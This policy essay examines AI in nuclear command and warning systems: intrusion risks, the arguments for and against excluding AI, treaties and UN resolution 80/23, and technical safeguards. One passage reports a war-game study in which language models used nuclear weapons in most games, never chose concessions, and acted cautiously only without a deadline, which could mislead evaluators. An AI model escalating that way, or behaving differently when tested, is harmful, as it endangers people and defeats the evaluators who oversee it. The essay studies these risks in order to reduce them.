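An intruder who can copy messages from a server can often delete or alter them too. Even a program that only copies files may be able to download new instructions later. Engineers who discover it can examine what it has done, but this won't reveal what its owner intends to do next. Acton extends his escalation argument to these intrusions, because a government might mistake spying on its nuclear command system for preparation to disable it.

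Recent events make that suspicion more reasonable. The United States has acknowledged using cyber capabilities in its 2025 attack on Iranian nuclear facilities and against Venezuela in January 2026, according to *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*. A government that finds an American program in its command network can now point to public examples of the United States using cyber operations alongside force.

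The defender then has two bad options. Shutting down the affected computers removes the intruder but may cut the leadership off from some of its forces, and a rival may see the sudden silence as preparation for war. Leaving the computers running preserves communications for now but risks losing them when they are most needed. A separate backup network makes the choice easier if the intruder hasn't compromised it too.

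Spies have an incentive to be careful, because discovery would end their access and risk escalation. But AI could increase the number of intrusions by making them cheaper, and defenders who use AI will probably discover more of them. Both changes would give governments more chances to misjudge what they have found.

### Reassurance and verification

Better surveillance can also calm a crisis. If a rumour spreads that Russia is preparing an attack, images of its launchers in their garrisons and its submarines in port are evidence against it. Long argues that AI could improve warning by combining sensor data with intelligence on a rival's readiness and patrols, and considers the added risk of false alarms modest. The benefit is greatest when the software reports ordinary activity as reliably as unusual activity, so that analysts know what is normal.

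Images that reassure Washington may alarm Moscow, because they show the United States where to aim. Governments can reduce that fear by limiting how they use what they learn. For example, David Logan, quoted by Stefanick, suggests that the United States could limit submarine hunting that threatens China's missile submarines, although this would give up some advantage in a conventional war.

AI has a more lasting use in arms control. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, has expired, and any successor would need a way to detect cheating. The Federation of American Scientists lists some kinds of verification support among the lower-risk uses of AI. Software could sort through satellite images and flag any that may show undeclared launchers for inspectors to review.

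Verification needs much less accurate tracking than a first strike does. Suppose a country secretly keeps 20 launchers above a treaty limit, and each has only a 1 percent chance a month of being photographed and recognised. Over a year, the chance of catching at least one is

$$1-0.99^{20\times12}\approx 0.91$$

or 91 percent. An attacker has to find every launcher at the same moment, but an inspector needs to find only one illegal launcher at any time during the year. Surveillance far too weak to threaten a country's retaliatory force could therefore still expose cheating.

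An inspector has to tell an illegal launcher from a permitted one. A treaty could require each side to park all its permitted launchers in the open on an agreed day, so that any launcher seen elsewhere that day would be a violation. The permitted launchers could then drive away, and within half an hour the images would be of little use for targeting them.

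## Arguments over how far to keep AI out of nuclear decisions

Almost nobody wants software to order a nuclear attack by itself. But keeping AI out of all the work that comes before the order would mean giving up benefits, including better surveillance and arms control. The dispute is therefore mainly over which parts of that work a ban should cover: detecting an attack, judging what an adversary intends, or drawing up the responses from which a president chooses.

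### Four places to draw the line

The narrowest ban on AI covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Chris McGuire, who worked on nuclear arms control at the State Department and later on AI policy at the White House, defends it in the ChinaTalk podcast interview *Nukes and AI*. McGuire calls the slogan "no AI in NC3" "profoundly wrong" and says AI "has to be throughout our NC3 complex" because it will greatly improve early warning. But he says "pressing the button must stay with the president". He applies this rule only to the first use of nuclear weapons in a war. After that, he expects commanders to delegate many decisions and AI to make some of them, perhaps including decisions on further nuclear use. He would also rule out fully autonomous nuclear weapons for the foreseeable future.

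A wider ban would also keep AI from shaping the advice and options a president receives. It would allow software that reports where a rival's launchers are, but not software that suggests what to do about them. Kimball (2026) comes close to supporting such a ban in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*. He warns that commanders under pressure may receive "algorithm-generated menus of response options" that leave out more creative solutions, but he calls for limits and independent audits rather than a ban on AI advice.

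Others care more about the kind of software than about its task. Saltini (2025), in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, writes that current deep-learning models, which include language models and most modern image classifiers, are "unfit for high-stakes military domains such as the nuclear domain". She calls them unreliable, opaque and vulnerable to new kinds of cyberattack, and warns that their behaviour may not match human values. Shanahan has similar doubts about language models, and the AI Now Institute about commercial foundation models. Applied strictly, this view would bar such models from missile warning and the intelligence that feeds it, but would leave systems based on hand-written rules in place. Saltini doesn't go that far, and sees some benefit in cautious use for intelligence collection, especially in narrow tasks with a backup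 system and human oversight.

The most permissive approach allows any use that passes testing. Saltini quotes Cotton as saying that Strategic Command was considering "all possible technologies, techniques, and methods" for modernising NC3. Jordan Schneider, ChinaTalk's host, gives the reasoning behind this approach. He would always choose a driverless taxi over one with an average human driver, and he expects AI to do intelligence work better than a "sleep-deprived 25-year-old" within five or ten years.

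Cotton and McGuire would permit much the same things in practice, because Cotton also wanted a human in the loop and McGuire also wants secure, reliable systems. Their positions rest on different principles, though. If software ever outperformed presidents in tests, someone who judged AI only by its performance would have a reason to let it decide, but McGuire's ban would still apply.

The table shows what each rule would permit if a government applied it strictly:

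| Task for AI | Ban on the order only | Ban on advice too | Ban on opaque models in warning and intelligence too | Any use that passes testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A classifier labels a photograph of a missile base | Yes | Yes | No | If it passes |
| A language model summarises reports about the base | Yes | Yes | No | If it passes |
| Software ranks possible strikes for the president | Yes | No | No | If it passes |
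| Software orders the first nuclear strike | No | No | No | Not while a human must stay in the loop |

### Control that depends on information

Critics of the narrowest ban argue that a president who decides on false information is only formally in control. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American organisation working to reduce nuclear dangers, based a study on this concern. Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) explain in *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* that NTI's science advisers feared that keeping a human in the loop "may be a necessary but insufficient approach", because new technology can make the information people rely on less trustworthy. The study team then interviewed 32 specialists, several of whom feared that an adversary could attack the president's sources of information and bring about "good decisions based on bad information".

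The study therefore started from the phrase "necessary but insufficient". The interviews did not measure it, and the study does not claim that the specialists agreed. But the concern is widespread. Kimball uses nearly the same words, and *AI for peace* (Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin, 2026) reports a similar warning from Nobel laureates, scientists and religious leaders who met at the Vatican in July 2026.

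One NTI interviewee described a danger that exists even without an attacker. A language model can produce a detailed, polished briefing in seconds, and a president may assume from the polish that subordinates have already thought hard about the contents. That assumption used to be reasonable, because staff needed many hours to prepare such a document.

Presidents have always depended on information gathered by others, and people have supplied plenty of bad information without AI. The American record on the school in Minab, for example, still listed it as a military site. The possibility of error therefore can't by itself justify a ban. AI makes the problem worse mainly when it also removes the means of noticing an error, as when the same software produces both a warning and the data used to check it.

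This is a good argument for keeping at least one source of evidence that AI has not processed, but a weaker one for keeping AI out of every other source.

### Tests for a war that has never happened

Allowing any AI system that passes testing makes sense only if the tests are informative, and developers have only simulations of a massed nuclear attack. Supporters of AI can point out that nobody has tested human warning crews or the older software against a real attack either. But engineers can read the older software's rules, and ten officers are less likely to all make the same mistake than ten copies of one model.

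The objection hardly applies to tasks with many real examples, such as recognising trucks. It is strongest for advice in a nuclear crisis, where experts may not even agree on what the right advice would have been.

An experiment with language models illustrates how such a test could mislead. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear superpowers. Over 21 games and 329 turns, each player assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ. The possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

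Tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95 percent of the games, and no model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lower level of escalation, but a rule that simulated accidents raised it to the maximum.

In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons and lost every contest against the other models. When it had a deadline, it used them every time and won 75 percent of its contests. An evaluator who ran only the games without a deadline would have judged it cautious, but a president facing incoming missiles would have only minutes to decide.

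The games are poor evidence of how a model would advise a real government. The states and the conditions for winning were artificial, and at least one scenario included a warning to a player that its opportunity might not come again. Each deadline was tied to a particular scenario, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the rest of the scenario. There were only 21 games and no human players for comparison, and newer models have replaced all three that played. Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official who joined McGuire on ChinaTalk, also points out that war game designers sometimes need nuclear use to happen so they can study what follows. Payne writes that "no one proposes that LLMs should make nuclear decisions" and presents the games mainly as a way to study how the models reason.

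### Attack, responsibility and imitation

Each connection to another network enlarges a nuclear system's attack surface. If each connection had a 1 percent chance a year of letting an intruder through, independently of the others, the yearly chance of at least one intrusion would be about 5 percent with five connections and about 40 percent with 50. For this risk, the number of connections matters more than the presence of AI. A classifier that takes pictures from one satellite feed adds little exposure, while an AI agent that searches 50 databases adds a great deal.

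Vaddi thinks scholars have perhaps focused "a little too much" on cyber risks, given how slowly AI is entering nuclear decision support. McGuire adds that AI can help detect forged material as well as create it. Saltini is less confident, because she considers present defences against attacks on AI systems inadequate. Vaddi's argument depends on how little AI nuclear command systems contain today, so it would weaken if armed forces adopted more.

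A ban would also fail to stop adversaries from using their own AI against the people in the command system, even though it would make the system itself harder to attack. As one of NTI's interviewees said, "You don't have to touch a system to attack it." A forged recording of a trusted adviser could reach a president over an ordinary phone. Shaw and colleagues also imagine an adversary manipulating or distracting officers with nuclear duties by exploiting the AI agents they rely on to help run their family lives.

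Another argument for exclusion is that AI makes it unclear who is responsible for a mistake. This is less of a problem for the launch order, which the president gives, than for decisions lower in the chain of command. If a language model leaves a crucial report out of a summary, the analyst never sees the report, the developer may not know what the summary was for, and the commander who approved the software saw good test results. A command could make an officer answerable for each AI-assisted assessment, but that officer would need to find out what the model had done. The argument is therefore stronger against opaque models than against AI in general.

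Hasty adoption could also spread. Saltini warns that when one nuclear state adopts AI, others may feel compelled to match it, offset it in another way or change their military doctrine. If they hurry, they may field worse systems. McGuire, who favours wide use of AI, shares part of this worry: "If other countries use systems prone to accidents, that's very bad for us."

A state that holds back can't count on its rivals to do the same, especially since it can't easily verify what software they use. States also have reasons to automate that don't depend on what their rivals do. McGuire thinks Moscow built Perimetr, its semi-automated launch system, because it did not trust its people to carry out an order, not because it expected a great strategic advantage. States are more likely to copy each other in surveillance, where one side's improvement directly threatens the other's forces.

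### The case for letting AI in

The simplest argument against excluding AI is that analysts have more data than they can examine. Vaddi extends this argument to nuclear war. Planners would have to track which targets were already destroyed and keep one warhead's explosion from destroying the next, while a president demanded answers minute by minute. Software could do this bookkeeping much faster than people. This supports using AI to sort and track information, but not letting it choose the response.

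Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, note that AI's faster processing of warning data is worth less against a country with a small arsenal, which produces less data to process. AI can also cause information overload as well as relieve it. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn of decision-makers facing a "firehose of information" in a crisis. If AI lets ten offices each write three times as many assessments, the backlog moves from the analysts to the president's staff.

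Supporters of AI also point out that human judgement has failed before. One Soviet case supports both sides. In *Out of the Loop*, an earlier version of their paper, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) recount that the Soviet Union built a computer program, VRYAN, to estimate the risk of an American first strike. Officials fed it selected data that tended to confirm their existing beliefs about American aggressiveness. The resulting bias contributed to a scare in 1983, when Soviet nuclear forces went to higher readiness during the NATO exercise Able Archer.

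The officials would have been biased even without the computer, but the program could present their own beliefs as the result of a calculation, which may have made those beliefs harder to question. An AI system can correct human error only if it has evidence beyond what its users have selected to suit their views.

Whether AI would give leaders more time to decide is harder to settle. Vaddi suggests that faster detection might give a president more time for a prudent decision. On Blair's timeline, saving two minutes on assessment would lengthen the president's deliberation from seven minutes to nine. By contrast, Kimball expects AI to leave less time for human judgement, and Slovic and Lin expect it to speed up escalation.

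Both effects are possible. After a launch, the missile's flight time sets the deadline, so a faster assessment leaves more time to think. Before a launch, the deadline depends on what the rival might do next, and faster planning on both sides brings it closer. The American officials who stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship needed time in which new evidence could arrive. If planners meet Cotton's goal of producing options in minutes instead of hours, a leader who acts at once will lose that time.

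Finally, a state that excludes AI may fall behind a rival that doesn't. McGuire says the Pentagon is reluctant to accept red lines beyond the decision to use nuclear weapons because automated weapons offer an advantage. This argument is serious for conventional combat, where the faster side may shoot first, but McGuire rejects it for the decision to use nuclear weapons. He says removing people from that decision "adds substantial risk for minimal benefit", since a human decision takes only a few very stressful minutes and the United States has planned extensively for the loss of its leaders. But a government might also seek advantages other than speed.

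### Automated launch as a threat

Threats of nuclear attack against a nuclear-armed country are often unconvincing, because carrying them out would invite devastating retaliation. Strategists compare such confrontations to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that a leader could do something similar by giving a computer control over whether to launch, since the prospect of retaliation would not stop the computer unless somebody had programmed it to take the damage into account.

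Perimetr had a defensive purpose. Schwartz and Horowitz write that, once activated, it monitored for radiation, ground tremors and changes in air pressure that would indicate a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil. If it detected them and the link to the leadership had failed, it passed launch authority to an officer in a bunker. The American writers Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued that the United States needs its own AI-based system to guarantee retaliation. Schwartz and Horowitz wanted to know whether automation could also help an aggressor.

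Researchers asked British participants to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. President Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his troops there. In one version of the scenario, he keeps control of the decision, while in the other, AI will launch automatically if Russia's warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed the order.

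The first study, in September 2023, had 800 participants from the general public, and the second, in February 2024, had about 1,060. Each participant read one version. The first study's automated version stated that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz dropped that sentence from the later studies because a real system might include a human override. In October 2024 they surveyed 117 Members of Parliament (MPs), who read both versions in random order.

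| Participants | Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | Support for defying the threat | Perceived risk of accidental launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public | 12 points higher with automation | Lower with automation | 13 points higher with automation |
| About 1,060 members of the public | Higher with automation | No clear difference | Higher with automation |
| 117 MPs | No clear difference, about 39% in both versions | About 9 points lower with automation | No clear difference |

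The MPs' answers are puzzling because automation made them less willing to defy Russia but did not make the threat seem more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a machine was in charge, or may have thought that backing down would be easier to justify to voters. The experiment did not test either explanation. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) summarize the work as showing that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down, but only the first public sample clearly showed both effects.

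The effect on MPs was also small, since nine percentage points is roughly ten people in a sample of 117. The earlier version of the paper compares both threats with a vaguer warning that did not mention nuclear weapons. Compared with that warning, an explicit nuclear threat under Putin's control moved MPs 0.39 points towards opposing the use of force on a seven-point scale, and an automated one moved them 0.56 points. By that measure, most of the shift came from making the nuclear threat explicit.

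A real target would have more reason to doubt the threat than the participants did, because intelligence agencies might not be able to confirm that the system was switched on. The experiments also did not test whether leaders would be willing to give up control of their own weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend that any state do so.

An automated threat depends on the opponent believing that nobody will stop the machine, so a human override would make the threat safer but less frightening. Automation also makes warning software far more dangerous. In the scenario, a false detection of a NATO missile could start a nuclear war without any further decision by Putin. A ban on automated orders would therefore have to survive opposition from governments that want the danger because it frightens their opponents.

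### One data stream for intelligence and decisions

The order to use nuclear weapons is a single act that a government can reserve for a person through codes and procedures, but intelligence work has no such act to reserve. Saltini and Shanahan both warn that AI in neighbouring systems can affect nuclear outcomes. In its policy, the United States promises human involvement in actions "critical to informing" the president's decisions on nuclear use, but that phrase could cover a great deal of intelligence work or very little.

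Fusion software can change the options a president sees even when nobody uses it for advice. Suppose it reports that ten of a rival's twelve launchers have left their garrison. Planners then drop the option of striking the garrison, because it would destroy only two launchers, and add an option to hunt for the others on the roads. If the software had reported all twelve in the garrison, a strike there might have been at the top of the list.

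Software that searches an archive has a similar but less noticeable effect. If it shows an analyst 50 reports out of 10,000, it strongly influences which explanations the analyst considers. A government could forbid AI to write or rank the options, but AI that helps produce the intelligence will still influence what those options are.

It can also be unclear which decisions count as nuclear orders. Looking perhaps 30 years ahead, Vaddi imagines a president approving "option 1A", an attack on China's nuclear forces, after which autonomous weapons already in the region strike individual targets without further approval. The president would have made the original decision, as McGuire's rule requires, but software would choose when and where some of the weapons struck. Vaddi also suggests that conventional weapons loitering near mobile launchers could take over some targets now assigned to nuclear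 weapons. Letting software direct such weapons at launchers during a conventional war would not break a ban on AI nuclear orders, but the attack might provoke a nuclear response.

One way to maintain the boundary is to keep all AI-processed data out of nuclear command. This would be hard to sustain, because nuclear staff would have less information than their colleagues in conventional forces and could get the rest from them by phone. Another way is to label every claim that came from AI. Nuclear staff could then keep the data, but this would work only if the labels stayed attached when the data was copied.

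A third approach is to regulate specific acts rather than the whole data stream. At a few points in the decision chain, someone formally grades confidence in a warning, raises the alert level, or adds or removes an option. A rule could require that person to have evidence that AI has not processed. This is practical for early warning because conventional software can supply separate infrared and radar results.

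Strategic warning is harder, because analysts might need days to work out which parts of the evidence depended on AI. Some photographs would have no human assessment because only software had examined them. A command could still let an AI-derived claim trigger another satellite pass or a review of the original images, but require a person to confirm the claim before changing the alert level.

Such a rule would delay the response to real preparations for war as well as to false alarms. A six-hour review would do little harm if an attack were a week away, but if the attack were five hours away, bombers could still be on the ground when it came.

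## Laws, commitments and technical safeguards

No treaty limits the use of AI in nuclear command. Governments have made political promises to keep people in control, but most of these concern the order to use nuclear weapons, not the intelligence that leads to it. A state that wants to stop false AI assessments from reaching its leaders must rely mainly on how it builds and tests its own systems.

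### Promises of human control

Britain, France and the United States made the broadest promise. In a joint statement to members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in July 2022, they promised to maintain human control and involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on the use of nuclear weapons. They repeated the promise at the United Nations on 31 October 2025, under a different American administration, in France's *Explanation of vote* (2025).

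The word "informing" extends the promise to intelligence and warning, but each government can decide which parts of that work are "critical". A duty officer's report that missiles are on the way clearly is, but software that selects which photographs an analyst sees may not seem critical until someone traces a mistake back to it. "Involvement" is also vague, since an officer who approves an assessment without looking at the evidence is still involved.

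In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", as quoted in the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The affirmation covered only the decision itself, so AI could still detect an attack, assess it and recommend a response. The two leaders announced no means of checking compliance, and Biden left office two months later. The affirmation matters mainly because China joined it. When the General Assembly took note of such pledges a year later, it named only China, the United States, France and Britain, and not the other five nuclear-armed states.

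The United States has had trouble getting other countries to adopt the 2022 wording. It included a version in the political declaration on military AI that it published in February 2023, but dropped it from the text that other countries joined that November.

### American law

In section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, one of the annual laws that set Pentagon policy, Congress declared that the use of AI must not weaken the rule that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires "positive human actions" (quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*). The section also protects the working of the weapons and the checks that show an order is genuine. These provisions do not cover the intelligence on which a president decides, so a president who ordered a strike because of a false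 AI assessment and the officers who carried it out by hand would both have complied.

The section is also only a statement of policy. It creates no offence and withholds no money, so a breach would have no automatic consequence. A bill introduced in 2023 went further and would have barred federal money for autonomous systems that launch nuclear weapons or select targets for them without meaningful human control. Congress did not pass the bill, which also would not have covered warning or intelligence.

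In the act for fiscal year 2026, Congress told the Pentagon to set up a team to develop a common method for assessing its AI models. The method could apply to software used in intelligence work, although Congress did not write the requirement for nuclear command. Congress passes a new act every year, so it has regular chances to turn the 2025 policy into a prohibition or extend it to warning systems.

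### The General Assembly's resolution

Mexico started work on a UN resolution in July 2025 and introduced the draft that October. Its representative stressed that the text would cost nothing and create no new mechanism or process, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). The General Assembly adopted the draft on 1 December as resolution 80/23.

The Assembly demanded that "human control and oversight" continue over nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems, including those that contain AI. This is broader than the Biden–Xi affirmation, which covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The preamble expresses concern about hallucinations, automation bias, misleading outputs and shortened time to respond, so the drafters plainly had bad information in mind as well as launches outside human control. But the resolution does not mention the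 satellites, archives and intelligence agencies outside NC3 that supply it with information.

The Assembly also urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies stating that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". It asked them to tell other countries, voluntarily, how they apply those policies. In UN documents, "nuclear-weapon States" normally means the five that the NPT recognises, so India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea could argue that this request was not addressed to them. The resolution has no legal force, even though the Assembly used the word "demands".

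The General Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the nine opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States. All but the Central African Republic had also voted no in committee. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2026) notes that every nuclear-weapon state either opposed the resolution or abstained, so China, which is not among the nine, must have abstained.

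Britain, France and the United States jointly explained that they voted against the resolution because it did "not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI, and they restated their own promise of human control. The complaint has some basis, because the resolution mentions benefits only for disarmament and reducing risk, and not, for example, that better software might reject a false alarm. Still, the resolution's demand differs little from what the three governments say they already do. They may have been more worried about letting other countries define human control than about human control itself.

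Bjertén and Varella (2025), in *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, show that the American delegation's objection to a "global governance regime" for AI concerned a separate resolution on military AI in general, although accounts of this vote sometimes mention it. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, suggests that the same outlook lay behind both American votes. That is plausible, but the delegation gave a different reason for opposing the nuclear text.

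Reactions to the resolution have been cautious. RSIS values it as a platform for further talks, while the Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) argues that rivalry and the divide between states with and without nuclear weapons limit it.

### What followed in 2026

The Assembly put the subject on its agenda for the session that opened in September 2026. In November, Mexico's foreign minister, Roberto Velasco, was still promoting a rule that humans must make any decision to use weapons of mass destruction. The remarks quoted in *México busca impedir que IA decida uso de armas de destrucción masiva* (Luna, 2026) describe this as a Mexican-led initiative but do not mention a new resolution. UN members had also met in Geneva in June under the separate resolution on military AI. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) calls this the first such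 gathering under UN auspices.

The NPT review conference in spring 2026 was an obvious place to go further, because all five recognised nuclear-weapon states belong to the treaty. Perera (2026) writes in *TPNW First Review Conference 2026* that it failed in May, but this brief account on a personal website is the only one to hand. Failure at an NPT conference normally means that members could not agree on a final document, as happened in 2015 and 2022. If so, the conference left no agreed position on AI, whatever individual delegations said about it.

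The 75 members of a different agreement, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, did agree on a position. On 4 December 2026 they called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control and warned about AI in command systems, according to *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use* (Lederer, 2026). All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the meeting. The members have already renounced nuclear weapons, so their call can only put pressure on others.

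| Text | Who is committed | What it covers | Does it reach intelligence and warning? | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint statement, 2022 | Britain, France, United States | Actions critical to informing and executing nuclear decisions | Yes, where a government considers the action critical | Political promise, restated in October 2025 |
| Biden–Xi affirmation, 2024 | United States, China | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No | Political promise |
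| Section 1638, fiscal year 2025 | United States | The weapons, proof that orders are genuine, and human action in carrying them out | No | Law, but only a statement of policy |
| Resolution 80/23, 2025 | Nobody, though it addresses all states | Human control and oversight of NC3 systems | Warning systems within NC3, but not outside intelligence | Recommendation |
| Call by members of the prohibition treaty, 2026 | No nuclear-armed state | Human control of nuclear weapons | It warns about AI in command systems | Political appeal |

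### Why compliance is hard to verify

Arms control inspectors can count missiles because a missile is large, takes months to build and usually has a known base, but software has none of these properties.

Secrecy is the first obstacle to inspection. A country that let a rival examine its warning model would give that rival the information needed to design inputs that fool it. If inspectors saw only the system's outputs, they could not tell whether a trained model, a set of fixed rules or a person had produced them.

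Software is also easy to change after an inspection. Inspectors could record a cryptographic hash of an approved program, a short number calculated from its file. Altering even one character of the file would change the number, so calculating it again on a later visit would show whether the program had changed without revealing what it does. But the country could run a different program between visits, or rig the computer to display the expected number. To rule that out, inspectors would need equipment they trusted running permanently inside a nuclear command post, which no nuclear power is likely to accept.

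Inspectors would also have many places to look. The Federation of American Scientists puts the American nuclear command system at over 200 components. If one of them contained forbidden software and inspectors checked ten at random, they would have less than a 5 percent chance of finding it. Even if they checked every component, they could still miss a language model at an intelligence agency whose reports reach the command post as ordinary text.

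Human control is even harder to inspect, because it depends on what people do. Two command posts could run identical software under identical written procedures, yet the officer in one might compare the radar data with the satellite data before approving a warning, while the officer in the other clicks "approve" after two seconds. Both officers would compare the data during an inspection, so inspectors would not see the difference.

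A state can most easily demonstrate that a launch needs a physical human action, such as two crew members turning keys too far apart for one person to reach both. This could support a ban on automated launch, but almost everyone already accepts that ban, and it does not address the intelligence that leads a president to order a launch.

### What rivals could share

Governments can reassure one another a little without opening their systems to inspection. The simplest way is to make a declaration. A government could declare, for example, that it will never confirm an attack on the basis of AI output alone. This is worth more than a general promise that "a human will decide", which is compatible with almost any use of AI in intelligence. Rivals could not verify the specific declaration, but legislators and officers in the country that made it would have a definite commitment to hold their government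 to.

Test standards would be more useful. Rivals could agree, for example, that developers should test infrared and radar channels together and count the false alarms that appear on both. Describing this method would reveal little, but publishing the results would show an enemy where the system is weak. The test cases should also stay secret, or an attacker could design a deception that passes them. Each side has a selfish reason to help the other reduce false alarms, because a false alarm in one country could kill people in the other. American officials reasoned this way in the early 1960s when they publicly described the coded locks on American weapons, partly to encourage the Soviet Union to adopt something similar.

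The European Leadership Network has proposed that officials discuss keeping human control while experts meet unofficially to work on technical questions, such as how to make human oversight work in practice. It also called for a halt on the riskiest kinds of AI until governments agree on a framework for judging the risk. The unofficial meetings are more realistic than the halt, which would be hard to verify. A state that suspected others of cheating would have little reason to keep to it.

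A 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents, which has no expiry date, already requires Washington and Moscow to tell each other at once if their warning systems detect unidentified objects, or show signs of interference, in a way that could create a risk of nuclear war. The agreement predates modern AI, but the duty would apply equally to a false detection by a trained model. The United States and China have no equivalent agreement.

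A notification need only give the time of the false alarm, confirm that officers have cancelled it, and list any movement of forces that the other side may have noticed. It need not identify the software. The cause can follow later, since finding it may take days, as it did with NORAD's faulty chip in 1980. But governments dislike admitting weakness, and attributing bomber movements to a computer error could look like a trick in the middle of a crisis. The explanation would be more believable if the two sides had exchanged routine messages about minor faults for years.

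### Safeguards inside one country's system

A government can make its own system safer without anyone else's consent. The most valuable safeguard is probably a warning path that bypasses AI. Engineers would split the signal from each sensor before any trained model receives it and send one copy through fixed-rule software to a separate screen. If a fault in the AI layer showed the same false attack on every channel it feeds, officers could see that the separate screen showed no attack.

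Running the older software alongside the AI would add cost and bring back many of the false alarms that the AI had learned to filter out. Officers would also need instructions in advance for what to do when the two systems disagree. If both systems had to detect an attack before it counted as confirmed, and the AI missed 1 percent of attacks while the older software missed 3 percent, up to 4 percent of real attacks would go unconfirmed. A government whose submarines can retaliate later can accept that risk more easily than one that relies on launching its silo-based missiles before they are hit.

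**Network separation**, if complete, denies intruders remote access, but staff still have to carry in data and software updates, which can contain malicious code. The Stuxnet program reached isolated computers at an Iranian uranium plant, probably on portable drives.

A one-way link is less drastic. It has a light source at one end of a fibre, a detector at the other, and no hardware for sending anything back. If the link points out of the nuclear network, engineers elsewhere can monitor the system's health but cannot send it commands. If it points inwards, like the link in a cross-domain guard, it keeps secrets from leaking out but does not protect against deception.

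A one-way link gives the sender no confirmation that a message arrived, so systems send everything several times. If one message in 1,000 gets lost and the losses are independent, sending each message three times reduces the chance of losing it completely to one in a billion. Repetition won't help if the receiving computer has crashed, so someone on that side has to notice that messages have stopped arriving.

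Recording where data came from would address errors that spread through copying. Each item would carry the sensor that produced it, the time of observation, the name and version of every model that processed it, and the person, if any, who checked it. An analyst could then see that three reports came from one source, or that a launcher's position was three hours old. If engineers discovered a flaw in one version of a classifier, they could also use the records to find and recall every assessment that had relied on it.

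Keeping such records is tedious and sometimes risky. Older message formats may have no room for them, and a report's origin may be more secret than its contents. People also lose the records when they retype or summarise reports. A command could make its software flag any claim that arrives without records, but should not reject the claim outright, because an urgent warning passed on by telephone would have none.

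Adversarial testing, in which a team tries to deceive or break into the system before an enemy does, can find weaknesses that ordinary accuracy tests miss. It requires skilled people with access to highly secret equipment, and they have to start again whenever the model changes. If a supplier releases a new version every three months and a full round of tests takes six weeks, a command that waits for the results will run an outdated version about half the time. Skipping the tests would keep the software current, but nobody would know how the new version fails.

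The ability to go back to an older system protects against a corrupted model, a failed update or a supplier's sudden departure, but crews can rely on it only if they practise using it. A command centre could run one randomly chosen shift a month without AI, which would keep crews in practice and show how much the AI improves their work. The duty officer should be able to switch back without asking permission, since the people who could grant it may be busy dealing with a false alarm. Maintaining the old equipment costs money, and switching to it could lose data for a minute or two at a critical moment.

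Limits on automatic forwarding keep a mistake from spreading before anyone has looked at it. In 1979 NORAD's simulated attack appeared at NORAD and other command posts at the same time, and in 1983 the Soviet alarm went up the chain of command automatically. Requiring a person to release each alert would have slowed both, but it also takes time. On Blair's timeline, four stops of 30 seconds each would use up two of the president's seven minutes for deliberation. For early warning, it is better to forward the sensor data immediately but hold back the label "attack" until one officer has compared the separate channels. For strategic warning, where hours are usually available, the officer can hold back the whole assessment.

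### Fail-safe reviews

These safeguards can interfere with each other. A one-way link, for example, may block the records that would show where a report came from. Someone therefore has to examine the system as a whole, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed country to do this through fail-safe reviews. Its *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (Isabelle Williams, September 2026) defines these reviews as comprehensive, independent and periodic. They are meant to make nuclear and related systems as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use.

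Williams argues that AI undermines three assumptions behind earlier reviews: that systems behave largely as their designers intended, that human judgement remains central, and that engineers can test a technology adequately before using it. She also wants a review to look beyond command and control, because AI in intelligence analysis, cyber operations and targeting can influence how leaders detect threats and interpret warnings. Few other proposals cover the whole path from sensor to president. That scope would make the review very large, and its members would need clearance from several agencies that do not readily show their systems to one another.

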